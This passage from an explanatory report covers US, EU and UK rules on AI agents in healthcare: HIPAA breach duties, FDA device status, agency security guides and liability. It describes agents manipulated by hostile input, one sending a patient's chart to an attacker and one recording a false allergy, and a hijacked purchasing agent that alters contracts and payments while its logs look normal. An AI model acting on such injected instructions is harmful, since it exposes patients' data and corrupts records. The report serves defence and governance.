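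2. **Can the clinic show a low probability that someone compromised the data?** HIPAA presumes a breach unless the clinic can. It has to consider how sensitive and identifiable the data is, who received it, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed it, and how far the clinic has reduced the risk. Here an attacker received a named patient's full chart, and a promise to delete it would be worth little.
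3. **Whom must the clinic tell, and when?** It must notify the patient without unreasonable delay and within 60 days, which means by 30 April. For a breach that affects fewer than 500 people, it can report to the health department after the end of the year. If the agent had sent out 600 charts, the clinic would have to notify the department within the same 60 days, and usually the news media too.

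The result might differ if the agent had sent the chart to the wrong cardiology practice. That practice has its own duty of confidentiality. If it reliably confirmed that nobody had read the chart, the clinic might be able to show a low probability that the information was compromised.

The 60 days begin when the clinic discovers the breach or would have discovered it with reasonable diligence, so poor monitoring doesn't necessarily give the clinic more time. If a vendor runs the agent, the vendor must tell the clinic within 60 days of discovering the breach, and a contract can require much faster notice. State laws may set shorter deadlines.

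The false penicillin allergy is different because no data leaves the clinic. The Security Rule requires organisations to protect records from improper alteration, but a false entry alone may not trigger HIPAA's duty to notify the patient. The clinic could therefore have to report a stolen chart that caused no physical harm, but not a false allergy entry that led to worse treatment. The clinic should still tell the patient about the false entry, since it could affect her care.

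### Which assistants are medical devices?

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. US law excludes software for administrative work and some software that advises clinicians. Software that advises clinicians is excluded only if it does not analyse medical images or signals and the clinician can independently check the basis of its recommendations. The table shows how these rules probably apply to the assistants discussed here.

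| Assistant | Probable position under FDA rules |
|---|---|
| Agent that only books appointments | Outside, as administrative software |
| Copilot that summarises a chart for a clinician | Usually outside, if the clinician can check the summary against the chart |
| Software that looks for tumours in scans | Medical device |
| Chatbot that recommends treatment to patients | May be a device, because the exclusion for advice covers only advice to professionals |
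| Reader that marks referrals as urgent or routine | Unclear, especially if code books the appointment before a clinician checks |

The Health Sector Coordinating Council warns that when a vendor adds AI capabilities to a product, the product may need further FDA review, depending on what it does with them. If an update lets a note-drafting copilot suggest diagnoses, the hospital using it should therefore ask again whether it needs FDA review.

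Cheek (2026), in *AI Enables Both Efficiency and a New Attack Surface in US Healthcare*, claims that the FDA's approval and change-control rules don't require tests of whether a device resists hostile input. He works for Flare, a security company that sells threat monitoring. His main example is the Predetermined Change Control Plan, in which a manufacturer and the FDA agree in advance how a model may change after approval. He is right that these plans weren't designed to address hostile input.

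Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires manufacturers of medical devices that can connect to the internet to have processes that provide reasonable assurance of cybersecurity, and a plan for handling flaws found after sale. The FDA's cybersecurity guidance for devices recommends threat modelling and penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a product. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices also mentions inputs crafted to deceive a model.

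The guidance isn't binding, and it doesn't set a maximum success rate for prompt injection. Cheek's claim is therefore fair if he means that the FDA has no specific standard for resisting manipulation, but it could mislead readers into thinking that manufacturers can ignore hostile input.

He also offers little evidence about regulated devices. He suggests that an approved device could fail 94 times out of 100, but that figure comes from Lee and colleagues' tests of general chatbots, which the FDA had not reviewed as devices. He adds that the buyer decides how secure a tool is if it falls outside device regulation, but he overlooks HIPAA, which applies to a provider's patient data whether or not the FDA regulates the software.

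### The CISA and NSA guide to agents

The US civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA (2026), released a guide to AI agents on 1 May with the National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is advice for government, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, and it has no special rules for hospitals.

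Its strictest recommendation is to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this would rule out the referral agent, because every letter contains patient data. The guide also advises organisations to consider simpler ways to handle repetitive work, including dropping tasks of little value. The clinic could perhaps replace many of the letters with a web form that has fixed choices and uses no AI.

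The guide groups the risks into five kinds: excessive privileges, poor design and configuration, unexpected behaviour, failures that spread between connected parts, and unclear accountability. In one example that combines several of these, an organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to email, contracts and payments, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses, and uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because the trusted agent carried out every action.

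Many of the agencies' recommendations resemble the controls described earlier, but some add detail. The system should check an agent's permission at every request, because a decision made at start-up may be out of date. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. An uncertain agent should stop and pass the case to a person. The agencies acknowledge that present tests can be unreliable, so they advise organisations to expect unexpected behaviour and prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

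### The health industry's own guide

The Health Sector Coordinating Council, an American industry body that works with government on cybersecurity, announced its governance guide on 1 June in *Health Sector Publishes Framework A.I. Cybersecurity Governance* (2026). The guide uses "must" for many controls, but these are not legal duties. The College of American Pathologists' *New guide addresses cybersecurity risks in health care AI* (2026) notes that the council's working group has no regulatory authority.

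The guide is more permissive than the CISA and NSA guide because it accepts that agents will work with patient records. It asks for human approval before an agent changes a record, places a clinical order, contacts a patient, submits a bill or does anything hard to reverse. The amount of approval depends on the risk:

- For critical-risk agents, a person approves each of these actions.
- For high-risk agents, a person can approve categories of action, and the system logs each one.
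- Medium-risk agents may carry out routine actions that someone has approved in advance, with periodic human review.

The referral agent changes charts and messages patients, so its risk rating greatly affects the clerk's work. A critical rating would require so many approvals that the clerk might start giving them without much thought. The medium rating would suit sending the rebuilt agent's fixed appointment message, but not recording a new allergy.

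The council also recommends having a way to stop an agent partway through a series of actions, and testing it at least once a year. Under the guide, hospitals with fewer than 200 beds can give all of this work to an existing committee, such as the patient safety committee, instead of creating a new one.

### The European Union and the NHS

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to a direct duty to resist manipulation, because it requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their use, output or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. This wording seems broad enough to include prompt injection, though the article doesn't name it.

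The duty covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. In healthcare, these include AI in medical devices that need an outside body's assessment, emergency triage systems, and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. The duty probably would not cover an agent that only books outpatient appointments.

These duties don't apply yet because the EU postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists directly, such as emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

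The EU's general data protection law, the GDPR, already applies to all these assistants. Its definition of a personal data breach includes unlawful alteration as well as disclosure. A security failure that put a false allergy in a patient's chart could therefore count as a breach, even if no data left the clinic. The clinic would have to notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it was unlikely to put anyone at risk. The clinic would also have to tell the patient if the risk to them was high.

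The United Kingdom has kept very similar data protection rules, which apply to the NHS. NHS England's advice to keep Copilot agents out of patient records is stricter than the American industry guide. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre co-wrote the CISA and NSA guide, so the guide's advice to avoid sensitive tasks is official British advice too.

### Who answers for what?

Responsibility depends partly on who could have prevented the harm. The table shows the usual division in the United States.

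| Party | What it controls | What it answers for |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training and resistance to hostile text | Its contract with the software vendor, and HIPAA duties if it handles patient data for a provider |
| Software vendor | The product's tools, checks and default settings | Its contract and HIPAA duties, and FDA duties if it makes a medical device |
| Health organisation | The choice of product, its permissions, monitoring and staffing | Access limits, logs, breach notices, and its own negligence |
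| Clinician | Decisions about the patient's care | The professional standard of care |

These responsibilities overlap. Suppose a physician gives a patient a less effective antibiotic because of the false penicillin allergy, and the patient becomes seriously ill. The developer's model copied the allergy, the vendor's product didn't mark it as unverified, the clinic let the agent record it, and the physician relied on it. According to the Health Sector Coordinating Council, liability for such harm may fall on the organisation, the vendor, the clinician or some combination, and the law is changing quickly.

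A court would probably ask what each of them could reasonably have noticed. The council recommends recording what the AI produced, what the clinician decided and why. Such a record could protect a physician who had no reason to doubt the entry. It could also show that the clinic asked a clerk to approve 60 actions an hour, which would make the clerk's approval a weak defence for the clinic.

A clinic can use its contract with a vendor to settle in advance who pays, for example by requiring the vendor to cover losses caused by its product. The clinic should also ask whether its cyber and malpractice insurance excludes claims involving AI. If it runs an openly available model itself, it usually has no warranty and no developer that has agreed to share the cost.
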